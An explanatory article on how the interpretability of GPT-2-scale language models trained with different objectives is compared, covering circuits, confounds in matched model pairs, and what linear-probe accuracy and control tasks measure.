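# Comparing the interpretability of GPT-2-scale language models trained with different objectives

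## What is being compared when one language model is called more interpretable than another?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Engineers choose its architecture and its training objective, the quantity that training minimises, such as the error in predicting the next word. They do not choose what the network learns in order to reduce that error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. Most interpretability research studies models that have already been trained, but some researchers change the training objective and test whether the resulting model is easier to understand than an ordinary one. They often use models about the size of GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, and they use "interpretable" to mean several different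 things.

### One token's path through GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small has 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. (Older papers sometimes give 117 million, an early miscount by OpenAI.) According to *GPT-2*, the model card on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, OpenAI trained the GPT-2 models on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. GPT-2 Small processes up to 1,024 tokens at a time, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 50,257. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads (144 in all) followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

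*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied how GPT-2 small picks the right name to finish a line like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". For each token, such as the final "to", the model adds a list of 768 numbers representing the token to a second list representing its position in the sentence. The sum is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

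In the first layer, each attention head compares "to" with itself and with every earlier token, gives each a weight, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the stream. Attention is the only route by which information passes from one token to another. The MLP then works on each position separately: it expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function, compresses the result back to 768 and adds that too. The other eleven layers repeat the procedure. If a and m stand for what the attention heads and the MLP of a layer add, the stream after the last layer is a plain sum:

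h₁₂ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₁₂ + m₁₂)

At each layer, this vector is the model's representation of the token. After layer 12, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which turns 768 numbers into 50,257 scores, one per vocabulary token. A final function converts the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues found that, across 100,000 sentences like the Mary-and-John example, the correct name outscored the other name 99.3% of the time and received an average probability of 49%.

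Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that one could rotate a model's residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. The 200th number in one model's residual stream vector therefore has no natural correspondence to the 200th number in another's. Since the vectors can't be compared number by number, any comparison between models needs some other method of measurement.

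The most direct of these is ablation, which replaces part of a model's activations (the numbers it computes for a particular input) with zero, an average or another fixed value to see what changes. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the usual value of earlier ones as a constant. They instead used averages over similar sentences with three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar. They used such interventions to identify a circuit, a subset of components and connections proposed as the mechanism of one behaviour. Their circuit has 26 attention heads, some of which detect that "John" occurs twice, while others turn attention away from him and a few late heads copy "Mary" to the final position. A circuit is faithful to the degree that it reproduces what the full model does, for the same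 reasons.

### Why so many comparisons use this size

A claim about training objectives requires at least one model for each objective, and preferably several, each trained from a different random starting point (seed). At GPT-2 scale, a single researcher can train this many models. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained two models with GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, 12 heads and 768 dimensions on 50 million tokens of children's stories, each in less than two hours on one H100 graphics processor. MosaicML, a company that makes software for training models, chose the sizes of its own GPT-2 models partly because one multi-processor machine is enough for rapid experiments.

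The released model is also a convenient common starting point. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, continued training it in seven separate runs on the same billion tokens in the same order, producing one ordinary control and six variants. Hugging Face counts about ten million downloads of the model in a month, and *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) still uses GPT-2 Small as a test case, alongside Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, the larger of which is more than 500 times its size. A difference between two objectives at 124 million parameters may not hold at 70 billion, so it has to be tested there.

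### The training variants

Next-token prediction is the ordinary objective and the usual control. At every position the model pays a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The loss is 0.71 when the model gives "Mary" a probability of 49%, and it would be 4.6 at a probability of 1%. Attention is restricted so that later tokens don't affect the calculation.

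Masked prediction, which Google used to train BERT in 2018, hides some tokens in a passage and trains the model to predict them. Attention runs in both directions, so the model can use the words after a hidden token as well as those before it.

Masked text diffusion, the form of text diffusion that most of these comparisons use, hides anywhere from almost none of a passage to all of it during training. Vicentino draws a random number t between 0 and 1 for each training example, hides each token with probability 1 − cos²(πt/2), and scores the model only on the hidden tokens. Training at every level of masking lets the model generate text by starting with a fully masked passage and filling it in over many rounds (100 in Vicentino's case), keeping its most confident predictions each time. The model also needs an extra module that supplies t, which is partly why Vicentino's diffusion model has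 31.6% more parameters than its next-token counterpart. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) calls separating the objective from architecture and initialisation a central challenge for such comparisons.

*Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) describes multi-token prediction as a method in which one shared network has several output layers. One layer predicts the next token, another predicts the token after that, and so on. They all use the same representation, so it must carry information about more than the next token.

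In next-latent prediction, the extra target is a representation instead of a token. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) keeps the next-token loss and adds a small second network. This network is trained to predict the final-layer representation at the next position from the final-layer representation at the current position and the token that actually follows. Another loss term penalises differences between the token probabilities that the predicted and real representations would produce. The finished model can generate text without the second network.

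In its pure form, joint-embedding prediction predicts no tokens. Dinh and Vo (2026) describe this form in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*. One encoder processes a passage with gaps, and a second encoder, whose weights are a slowly updated average of the first one's, processes the complete passage. A predictor then tries to match the second encoder's representation of the missing part, with squared distance as the loss. The known risk is collapse, in which both encoders give every passage the same vector, making the loss zero and the representations useless. LLM-JEPA, as described in *ER-JEPA* (2026), combines next-token prediction with a joint-embedding loss over paired views of the same content, such as a description and the matching code. Unlike the pure form, it therefore has a loss that ties its representations to actual words.

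Adversarial training keeps the next-token task but makes the inputs harder. Elimadi's procedure uses ten search steps to look for the small shift in the token embeddings that raises the error most. It then trains the model on a weighted sum of the losses on clean and shifted inputs, (1 − α) × clean loss + α × adversarial loss. This is meant to make the model depend less on fragile details of its input.

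Weight sparsity belongs in this comparison, although it is a constraint on the weights and doesn't change the training objective. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train models on next-token prediction, but after every update they set all except the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each unit therefore has fewer connections for a researcher to trace.

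### Five things "more interpretable" can mean

When a team reports that one of these variants is more interpretable than the next-token control, they may mean that some property is easier to decode. A property is decodable if a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on frozen representations, can predict it. Teoh and colleagues use probes this way to measure how well a representation predicts tokens up to 20 places ahead.

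The claim may instead be about geometry. Representations with 768 numbers can vary in hundreds of directions or mostly in a few, and effective rank counts the directions in substantial use. Researchers disagree about whether using fewer directions is better. Teoh and colleagues take a low effective rank as a sign that a model has compressed the world it describes, while Dinh and Vo watch for a falling effective rank as a symptom of collapse.

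In a third sense, a model is interpretable if its activations split into features a person can name, such as "text inside quotation marks". Researchers usually look for these features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild those activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary. People, or another language model, then try to label the features. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar sense when it reports that representations become more disentangled, and closer to human concepts, as the models grow.

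All three concern what the representations look like, whereas the claim that a model has smaller circuits concerns its computation. Researchers test this claim by ablating as much of the model as they can while preserving one behaviour to a chosen level of faithfulness. Gao and colleagues find that circuits measured this way are roughly 16 times smaller in their sparse models than in ordinary models with a similar training loss. They call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability".

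Measures of interpretability are presumably proxies for how well a person who has studied a model can predict what it will do next. That ability can be tested by having the person forecast the model's behavior on new inputs. In a small example from Gao and colleagues, a circuit determines how the model closes a nested list in Python code by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a long list should dilute the average and make the model close the list wrongly. The full model failed as predicted, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. However, the forecasters had built the model and spent about a day on each circuit, so a stranger with the same diagram might do worse.

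One model can be more interpretable than another in one of these senses and less interpretable in another, without anyone having made a mistake. In a hypothetical example, a team examines how two models, A and B, make verbs agree with their subjects ("the keys are", "the key is"). The models have the same architecture, data and next-token error. The figures below are invented.

| Sense of "more interpretable" | Instrument | Model A | Model B | Favours |
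|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property easier to decode | Linear probe for singular or plural | 97% correct | 88% correct | A |
| Simpler geometry | Effective rank, out of 768 | 310 | 140 | B |
| Nameable features | Sparse autoencoder, share of features that raters can label | 41% | 63% | B |
| Smaller circuit | Ablation, connections needed at 90% faithfulness | 400 | 2,600 | A |
| Better human prediction | Forecasts of the verb in new sentences | 74% correct | 91% correct | B |

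The results in the table are consistent with one another. Model A stores grammatical number in a single direction, so a linear probe can read it easily. A also stores a lot of detail about style and spelling, which raises its effective rank and adds many unrelated features to the autoencoder's dictionary. Model B has dropped much of that detail. It stores number one way in questions and another way in statements, so a single linear boundary misclassifies some sentences, though B's later layers account for the difference. B's circuit is large because several of its heads do the same job. A's simpler circuit describes only the kind of sentence the team used to find it. When a new sentence opens with a distracting noun, parts of A outside the circuit determine the verb, and readers who trusted the diagram predict the wrong one.

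A real experiment found something close to the last of these splits. Drori's replication of the sparse-model work, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), extracted circuits for choosing between "him" and "her" from sentences whose two names always differed in gender. On sentences with two names of the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits scored close to zero, so they would have mispredicted the model's answer on most of those sentences. The split between representations and circuits also appears in practice. The activations of Elimadi's adversarially trained GPT-2 Small are easier for a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct than those of its control, but whether its circuit for the Mary-and-John task is also smaller depends on how faithful the circuit is required to be.

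## What has to be held equal besides the training objective?

The ideal way to test whether an objective makes a model more interpretable is to train two models that differ only in their objective and apply the same interpretability method to both. Few published comparisons come close to this. A team that switches from next-token prediction to masked diffusion usually also changes the attention mask, often adds a module, and sometimes uses different data or starting weights. Any of these changes could make a probe more accurate or a circuit smaller, and researchers can't tell from the measurement alone which change was responsible.

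### What changes along with the objective

Training data is the most obvious thing to hold equal. Whatever its objective, a model trained only on children's stories has little to represent beyond simple words and plots. Its representations may therefore use fewer directions than those of a model trained on web text, and may split into features that are easier to name.

Two models that read the same text can receive unequal amounts of training, because masked prediction scores only the hidden tokens. *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (Xue, Xie et al., 2025) gives the hidden share as 15–25% for traditional masked prediction and about 50% on average for masked diffusion. After a billion tokens, a masked model might look cruder than its control because it has made far fewer scored predictions.

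Differences in starting weights can persist through later training. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) continued training a 150-million-parameter encoder, a model that reads text in both directions, on French biomedical text. One copy used masked prediction throughout. Another trained on next-token prediction for 10 billion tokens, then returned to masked prediction for 1 billion. Although both copies finished with the same architecture and objective, their frozen representations differed. When a medical fact was hidden in a long document, a classifier reading those representations detected it 62.2% of the time in the copy that had switched objectives and 51.6% of the time, close to chance, in the copy that had not.

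The attention mask can mislead a probe more directly. In "The bank was steep and muddy", a next-token model's representation of "bank" can draw only on "The bank", so no probe could recover whether the word means a riverbank or a lender. A masked model's representation can also draw on "muddy". An ordinary next-token model can't be trained with bidirectional attention, because it would then have access to the tokens it has to predict, but a masked-diffusion objective can be trained with causal attention. Xue and colleagues did this by training a causal model of GPT-2 Small's size to predict tokens in random order, with an added signal for the position of the next target. This objective is mathematically equivalent to masked diffusion, and next-token prediction is the special case in which the order always runs left to right. On the same web text, the random-order model learned much more slowly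 at first than the left-to-right model. The design removes bidirectional attention from the comparison, but each token in the random-order model still has a random part of the passage as context instead of everything before it.

Extra modules add capacity. Vicentino's diffusion model, for example, has a module that supplies the masking level, and it has 39.1 million more parameters than the next-token model. He suggests that a different output layer may also contribute to the difference, which is close to the size of one GPT-2 unembedding matrix (50,257 × 768, or 38.6 million). The diffusion model may therefore have separate input and output matrices, while the next-token model uses one for both. That alone could affect the geometry of the diffusion model's final layers.

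Hyperparameters matter even when data and budget are fixed. The 8-billion-parameter baseline in *Physics of Language Models* (2026) scored 2.5 points above a transformer that Nvidia had trained on the same data with the same budget. Batch size and weight decay can also change geometry even when the objective stays the same. Using the same settings for both models only partly solves the problem, because a learning rate that suits next-token prediction may suit masked prediction less well. Masked prediction also has a setting that next-token prediction lacks, the share of tokens to hide. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) tested shares of 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* and found that the best share depended on model size and task.

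The same study shows how the choice of checkpoint can reverse a ranking. Its 610-million-parameter models trained for 42,000 steps. On sentence classification and question answering, the next-token model led for roughly the first 10,000 steps, and then the masked model overtook it. On tasks that label individual words, the next-token model stayed ahead to the end. Comparing many checkpoints is safer. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) does this for three architectures, with six seeds each, by giving every model the same sequences at the same steps. The method would work equally well for comparing objectives.

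Finally, the same layer and token position can serve different purposes in two models. At the word "keys", the last layer of a next-token model helps predict the following word, perhaps "are". The last layer of a masked model has to predict a word there only if "keys" is hidden. A probe for some property of "keys" may therefore work better on the masked model at the last layer but equally well on both models at the middle layers. Probing every layer and several positions guards against this problem.

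Even a well-matched pair of models needs a suitable method of comparison. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) studies MDLM and SEDD, two 124-million-parameter diffusion models with the same GPT-2 architecture, trained on the same web text but with different diffusion objectives. The paper compares their sparse autoencoder directions directly, although the residual streams of separately trained models have no natural correspondence. The directions could therefore match poorly even if the objectives had identical effects.

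### Why the losses are not comparable

Training both models to the same loss doesn't ensure that they have learned the language equally well, because the losses measure different tasks. For example, a toy language might have only two sentences, "red apple" and "green pear", which are equally common. A model that has learned this language perfectly will have a different loss depending on the task. In next-token prediction, its loss is log 2, or 0.69, on the first word and zero on the second, an average of 0.35 per word. In masked prediction, its loss is zero when one word is hidden and 0.69 per word when both are hidden.

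Masked diffusion averages over many such tasks. With the right weighting, its loss does say something about the probability of a whole passage x. If t is the probability of hiding each token, Xue and colleagues give the relation as

−log p(x) ≤ ∫₀¹ (1/t) · E[ Σ over hidden tokens of −log p(xᵢ | visible tokens) ] dt

In the toy language, the right-hand side is 0.69 per sentence, the same as the next-token total. For an imperfect model, it is only an upper bound on −log p(x), whereas the next-token loss equals −log p(x) exactly. A diffusion loss may therefore be higher because the bound is loose rather than because the model is worse. Vicentino's formula omits the 1/t weight, so even this relation doesn't hold between his final losses of about 1.6 and 3.4, and he warns readers not to compare them. Losses based on distances between representations, as in joint-embedding prediction, aren't measured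 in probabilities.

### Matching steps, compute or performance

Vicentino trained both models for the same number of steps, 20,000, with 32 passages of 512 tokens per step. Each model therefore saw about 328 million tokens, or six and a half passes through a dataset of 50 million. The next-token model's loss on unseen stories reached its minimum of 1.589 at step 14,000 and had risen to 1.622 by the end, a sign of overfitting. The diffusion model reached its lowest loss, 3.412, at the last step. It may have kept improving because random masking changes which tokens it must predict on each pass through the stories, or because it was the larger model.

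A probe applied at step 20,000 would compare a next-token model that has begun to memorise its stories with a diffusion model that hasn't finished learning. Using each model's best checkpoint would avoid the overfitting but give the diffusion model 6,000 more steps. Vicentino didn't measure representations, and he ran only one seed. His most striking result was that 93.4% of the diffusion model's stories had a unique five-word opening, against 3.3% of the next-token model's. That comparison is also confounded, because he used different temperature settings for the two models and applied a repetition penalty only to the diffusion model.

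Matching compute gives nearly the same comparison here, since the runs took 107.9 and 113.0 minutes. It is fairer when one objective requires a second network or an extra search at every step. But the same compute can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. Madsen and colleagues found that, at fixed compute, larger models did better on some of their interpretability measures and models trained for longer did better on another, so two teams could use the same compute and disagree about which model was more interpretable.

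A model may look simple because it can do less, so researchers also match performance. They choose a task that both models can perform and compare checkpoints with similar accuracy, or compare only the examples that both models get right. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, used only examples that both models got right. For one pair of models, this left 86.1% of the Mary-and-John sentences but only 20.3% of the Countdown puzzles, which ask for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number. The circuits they found for Countdown therefore describe only the minority of puzzles that both models solved.

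Models matched on one task can also differ on another. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), which searches over architectures and objectives on limited data, treats lower loss as insufficient and measures which language abilities each objective improves or worsens. Accuracy on a particular behaviour seems the most relevant thing to match for a claim about how a model performs that behaviour, while compute is the most relevant for a claim about what an objective achieves on a given budget. A difference that remains under both kinds of matching is much harder to attribute to unequal training.

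### Ettin: a nearly matched pair at six sizes

Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, came close to the ideal design. Their Ettin models come in six sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Each size has an encoder trained on masked prediction and a decoder (a model with causal attention) trained on next-token prediction. Both use the same data, layers, learning rate and training schedule. The 150-million-parameter pair has GPT-2 Small's width of 768, but 22 layers instead of 12. The base phase of training alone covers 1.7 trillion tokens. Weller and colleagues saved 236 checkpoints of each model and released the order of the data, so other researchers can compare a pair at many points in training.

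The pairs differ in ability. The 150-million-parameter encoder scored 89.2 on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, while the 400-million-parameter decoder scored 88.2. Decoders did better on average at generative tasks. Training a finished model on the opposite objective for 50 billion tokens didn't close these gaps. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had found that starting with next-token prediction and then switching to masked prediction was better than masked prediction alone. Weller and colleagues suspect that this is because the earlier study trained on fewer tokens, 100 billion, and learning from every token, as next-token prediction does, helps more when there is less training. If so, two studies can disagree about objectives because they trained on different amounts of data.

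Two differences besides the objective remain within each Ettin pair. The attention mask changes with the objective, and for most of its training the encoder is trained to predict only 30% of tokens, about 510 billion of the 1.7 trillion in the base phase. Measuring the two models differently can add a third difference. Weller and colleagues report that encoders choose gender-neutral pronouns more often than decoders and attribute this to masked prediction. But they had the encoders fill in a hidden pronoun and compared the probabilities the decoders assigned to complete sentences, so part of the difference could come from the test method.

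### LLaDA, Qwen2.5 and Dream

Researchers have also tried to isolate the effect of the objective using existing models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, roughly 60 times the size of GPT-2 Small. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* compares three such models. LLaDA was trained from scratch on masked diffusion, Qwen2.5 was trained on next-token prediction, and Dream was initialized with Qwen2.5's trained weights and then trained on diffusion. The paper measures the cosine similarity between each token's representation at one layer and at the next, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction.

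In LLaDA, similarity stays above 0.95 through roughly the first 13 layers, so those layers barely change a representation's direction. Neither Qwen2.5 nor Dream has such a plateau, and Dream's profile closely follows Qwen2.5's. The researchers then skipped the layers that changed the representation least, never two in a row, and tested the models on two mathematics and two coding benchmarks. The table gives the remaining accuracy, averaged over the four benchmarks, as a share of each model's original accuracy.

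| Model | 2 layers skipped | 4 layers skipped | 6 layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, instruction-tuned | 102% | 93% | 92% |
| Dream, base | 78% | 65% | 17% |
| Dream, instruction-tuned | 85% | 29% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | 85% | 43% | 5% |

The comparison of Qwen2.5 with Dream is better controlled because the two share an architecture and starting weights. It shows that diffusion training can leave an inherited similarity profile largely intact. It also weakens one trivial explanation of LLaDA's plateau, which is that the many identical mask tokens in a diffusion model's input during generation might make early representations unusually uniform. Dream's input contains these tokens too, but Dream largely keeps Qwen2.5's profile.

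The claim that the diffusion objective *causes* the plateau depends on a poorly controlled comparison between LLaDA and Qwen2.5. The models come from different developers and differ in training data, attention mask and depth (32 layers in LLaDA, 28 in Qwen2.5). A better control would be a next-token version of LLaDA trained from scratch on the same data, which the paper acknowledges it did not have.

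The paper also argues that diffusion training made Dream somewhat more tolerant of skipped layers than Qwen2.5. This claim depends on comparing the base version of Dream with the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5. When both are instruction-tuned, Dream retains 29% of its performance with four layers skipped, while Qwen2.5 retains 43%, so the apparent benefit may be due more to instruction tuning than to diffusion.

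Whether Dream keeps Qwen2.5's pattern also depends on how it is measured. Kong and colleagues estimated how much each connection contributes to an answer and selected the 1,000 most important in each model. Dream and Qwen2.5 shared about 320 of these connections on the Mary-and-John task and about 16 on Countdown. On Countdown, the average depth of the important components was layer 16.5 in Qwen2.5 and layer 4.8 in Dream. A second pair, LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA, showed a similar shift on that task. Dream's layers may therefore resemble Qwen2.5's in overall profile but perform different computations on some tasks. Kong and colleagues attribute the changes to the whole conversion, including its new data and way of generating text, and not to the objective alone.

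### When objective, architecture and supervision change together

Steerling-8B, the diffusion model built by Madsen and colleagues, is at the opposite extreme from Ettin. Its attention runs in both directions within blocks of 64 tokens but only backwards between blocks. Before the unembedding matrix, a concept module replaces the final representation with a sum:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

k̂ combines vectors for more than 33,000 labelled concepts, û combines vectors for unlabelled concepts that the model learns itself, and ε is the remainder. A separate annotation model labelled the training text. Three extra losses train the module to detect the labelled concepts, capture the rest of the representation in û, and keep k̂ and û from overlapping.

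If Steerling-8B is easier to understand than an ordinary model, the cause could be diffusion, the module, the labels or the extra losses. The project's four interpretability measures don't show whether it is easier to understand, because they are all defined on the concept module, so an ordinary model has no score. Some scores are also largely determined by the design. One measures how much of each prediction passes through the concepts, and removing ε would raise it to 100% by construction. The most independent of the four checks whether a concept's vector favours words that match its label, which no loss directly rewards.

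Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the module, using both next-token prediction and diffusion, which allows a more useful comparison. The two versions with the module can be scored on the same measures. Extrapolated to Steerling-8B's compute, the fitted trends give both versions the same share of prediction passing through concepts (91.5%). The next-token version does slightly better on the match between concepts and words, scoring 4.20 against 3.87 on a scale from 1 to 5. The trends are noisy and the attention masks still differ, but there is no sign that the model's interpretability comes from diffusion. The module also makes up a much larger share of the parameters in small models, at 89% of a 10-million-parameter version compared with about 4% of Steerling-8B, so a GPT-2-scale test would need a control for the added capacity.

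## What does the accuracy of a linear probe measure?

Researchers often start comparing a matched pair of models by testing which properties they can decode from each one. Suppose a linear probe for parts of speech is right 97% of the time on one model and 95% on the other. The first model may represent grammar more clearly, but the two-point gap could also come from the text, the labels or the probe.

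### How a probe works

For a representation h, such as the 768 numbers that GPT-2 Small holds for a token at one layer, a linear probe computes

p(label | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

The matrix A has one row of weights per label. Each label's score is a weighted sum of the 768 numbers plus an offset from b, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A probe for 45 part-of-speech tags has 45 × 768 + 45 = 34,605 parameters.

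To train the probe, researchers run the model over labelled sentences, store the vectors from one layer, and adjust A and b to lower the average of −log p(correct label). The model's weights stay fixed. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) used 39,832 sentences of hand-labelled news text, halved the learning rate whenever a pass through the data did not reduce the loss on held-out sentences, and stopped training after four such passes in a row. The probe's accuracy is the share of held-out words it labels correctly.

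### Four sources of accuracy

A probe can't recover information that the model never received. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, probed LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time and were standard before transformers. One task was supertagging, which assigns each word one of 1,327 categories describing how it combines with its neighbours. Probes on a forward-only language model trained on 63 million sentences reached 84.9% accuracy. Probes on an LSTM with random weights reached 85.4%, presumably because that LSTM read each sentence in both directions. When Zhang and Bowman joined a trained forward model to a trained backward one, accuracy rose to 93.1%. Comparing GPT-2 with a masked model has the same problem, because only the masked model sees the words that come after the one being probed.

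The information must also be in a form that a linear probe can use. Suppose a representation contains two numbers, x for the subject and y for the verb, each +1 for singular and −1 for plural. The subject and verb agree when x and y are equal. No weighted sum of x and y separates the agreeing pairs from the others, so a linear probe's accuracy on the four combinations is at most 75%. If another model also stores the product xy as a third number, a linear probe can be always right, although the two representations contain the same information. For this reason, Barez and colleagues consider it a misuse of probing to conclude from low accuracy that a property is absent.

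Larger probes and larger training sets raise accuracy too. An MLP probe could compute the product xy itself. Given enough examples, a probe can also memorise which labels go with which words. Zhang and Bowman's MLP probes for part of speech scored 96.7% on the first layer of their best language model and 93.7% on the same layer of an untrained LSTM. With 1% of the probes' training data, the scores were 94.8% and 74.5%.

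Finally, some labels are easy to guess from the word alone. A lookup table that gives every word its most frequent tag gets 89.9% of Zhang and Bowman's part-of-speech labels right, so a probe can improve on it by only about ten points. Supertags leave more room for improvement, since the same method gets 71.6% of them right.

### What an untrained baseline can correct

One precaution is to probe a model of the same architecture with random weights. Such a model still mixes information from neighbouring words into each word's vector, and does so consistently enough for a probe to use it. Zhang and Bowman tested this by training probes to identify a nearby word from an LSTM's vector for the current one. These probes did better on untrained LSTMs than on any trained one. Zhang and Bowman concluded that untrained models had high tagging scores because the probes memorised combinations of words.

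For GPT-2 Small, the baseline is much lower. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) reports part-of-speech accuracy of 89.6% with a linear probe on the trained model and 38.8% on the same model with all its weights reset to random values. With an MLP probe, the figures were 94.0% and 47.9%. The baseline is probably lower partly because of the architecture and partly because Li and colleagues trained their probes for only one pass through the data. On another of their tasks, deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, both probes scored 78.33% on the random model, the same as always giving the more common answer.

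A baseline described as "untrained" may keep some trained weights. Hewitt and Liang randomised the LSTM layers of ELMo, a language model from 2018, but kept its trained word vectors. A linear probe on the resulting model identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for the second layer of the fully trained ELMo. Resetting the word vectors as well would probably show a larger gain from training.

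Two models with the same architecture have the same untrained baseline, so subtracting it from both scores can't change which is higher. The baseline shows how much of each score depends on training, but not whether the higher-scoring model represents grammar better or merely makes words easier for the probe to memorise.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure memorisation directly. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. For example, "ran" might always be tagged as an adjective. These tags don't depend on grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

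They reported these results for ELMo, in percentages for the accuracies and percentage points for selectivity:

| Representation | Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
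| Untrained LSTM on ELMo's word vectors | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The large MLP is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags, but it memorises random tags far better, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, a common way to restrain a probe by randomly switching off some of its inputs during training, did not reliably reduce this memorisation. Shrinking the MLP to ten hidden units reduced it with almost no loss of accuracy on real tags.

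Probes on ELMo's layer 1 have higher accuracy, but probes on layer 2 have higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from layer 1, which is closer to the word vectors, and that the probe uses the words' identities to predict their parts of speech.

An invented example shows how the same reversal can happen between two models. The test set has 1,000 words to label as nouns or verbs. In this toy language, 800 of them are words like "table" and "eat" that always have the same label, and 200 are words like "walk" that can be either. Model A's vectors identify the word clearly but contain little information about its context. Model B's vectors have a direction for noun versus verb, computed from context, but identify the word only roughly. In the control task, a coin flip decides each word's label, which stays the same wherever the word appears.

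| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed words labelled correctly | 800 of 800 | 740 of 800 |
| Ambiguous words labelled correctly | 150 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 92% |
| Control accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Selectivity | 5 points | 32 points |

A has higher probe accuracy than B but lower selectivity. Selectivity is the more useful measure here because B does better on the ambiguous words, where memorising the word isn't enough.

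Selectivity can mislead, because it can fall when a representation gains information and loses none. Suppose the developers of model B append numbers to each vector that identify the word, and leave the existing numbers unchanged. The probe can now combine context with word identity, and its accuracy rises to 98%. Control accuracy rises to 95%, so selectivity falls from 32 points to 3.

Li and colleagues found evidence in GPT-2 Small that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe's capacity to memorise. A linear probe scored 48.8% on control tags with the trained model and 35.8% with the random one, while an MLP scored 69.6% and 45.7%. Control accuracy therefore partly reflects how easily a probe can identify words from the representation, which may well vary with the training objective. The last layer of a next-token model has to predict the following word and may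 keep less information about the current one. Its selectivity could then be higher than a masked model's even if the two represented grammar equally well. Reporting accuracy separately for ambiguous words would help to show whether a difference in selectivity comes from how the models represent grammar or from how easily a probe can identify words.

### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the purpose of control tasks as well as their design. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a property T and a representation R:

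I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label T before seeing the representation R, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Apart from sampling error, a probe's loss on new data is never lower than the remaining uncertainty, so the probe with the lowest loss gives the best estimate. On this view it makes no sense to restrict a probe because it might "learn the task", since any probe that can predict the label from the representation shows that the information is there.

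They also ask why memorisation should count against a probe, when knowing a language involves memorising many words. They argue that control tasks are a poor match for real ones. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task every occurrence gets the same label, so a lookup table is the ideal solution.

Their alternative is to compare the representation with a simplified version of itself, such as a fixed vector for the word without its context. The gain is the extra information in the full representation. For English parts of speech, about 0.39 bits of uncertainty remained with fixed word vectors and 0.23 bits with multilingual BERT, a gain of 0.16 bits. The gain was positive in only five of the eleven languages. It can't be negative in theory, because the full representation also identifies the word, but the probes had too little data to extract all the information.

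The same theory implies that a perfect probe would rank all models that read the same text equally. Pimentel and colleagues assume that a model gives every word in every context a different vector. If so, one could in principle work backwards from the vectors to the sentence, which means the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. This holds whether or not the model has been trained, and whatever its training objective.

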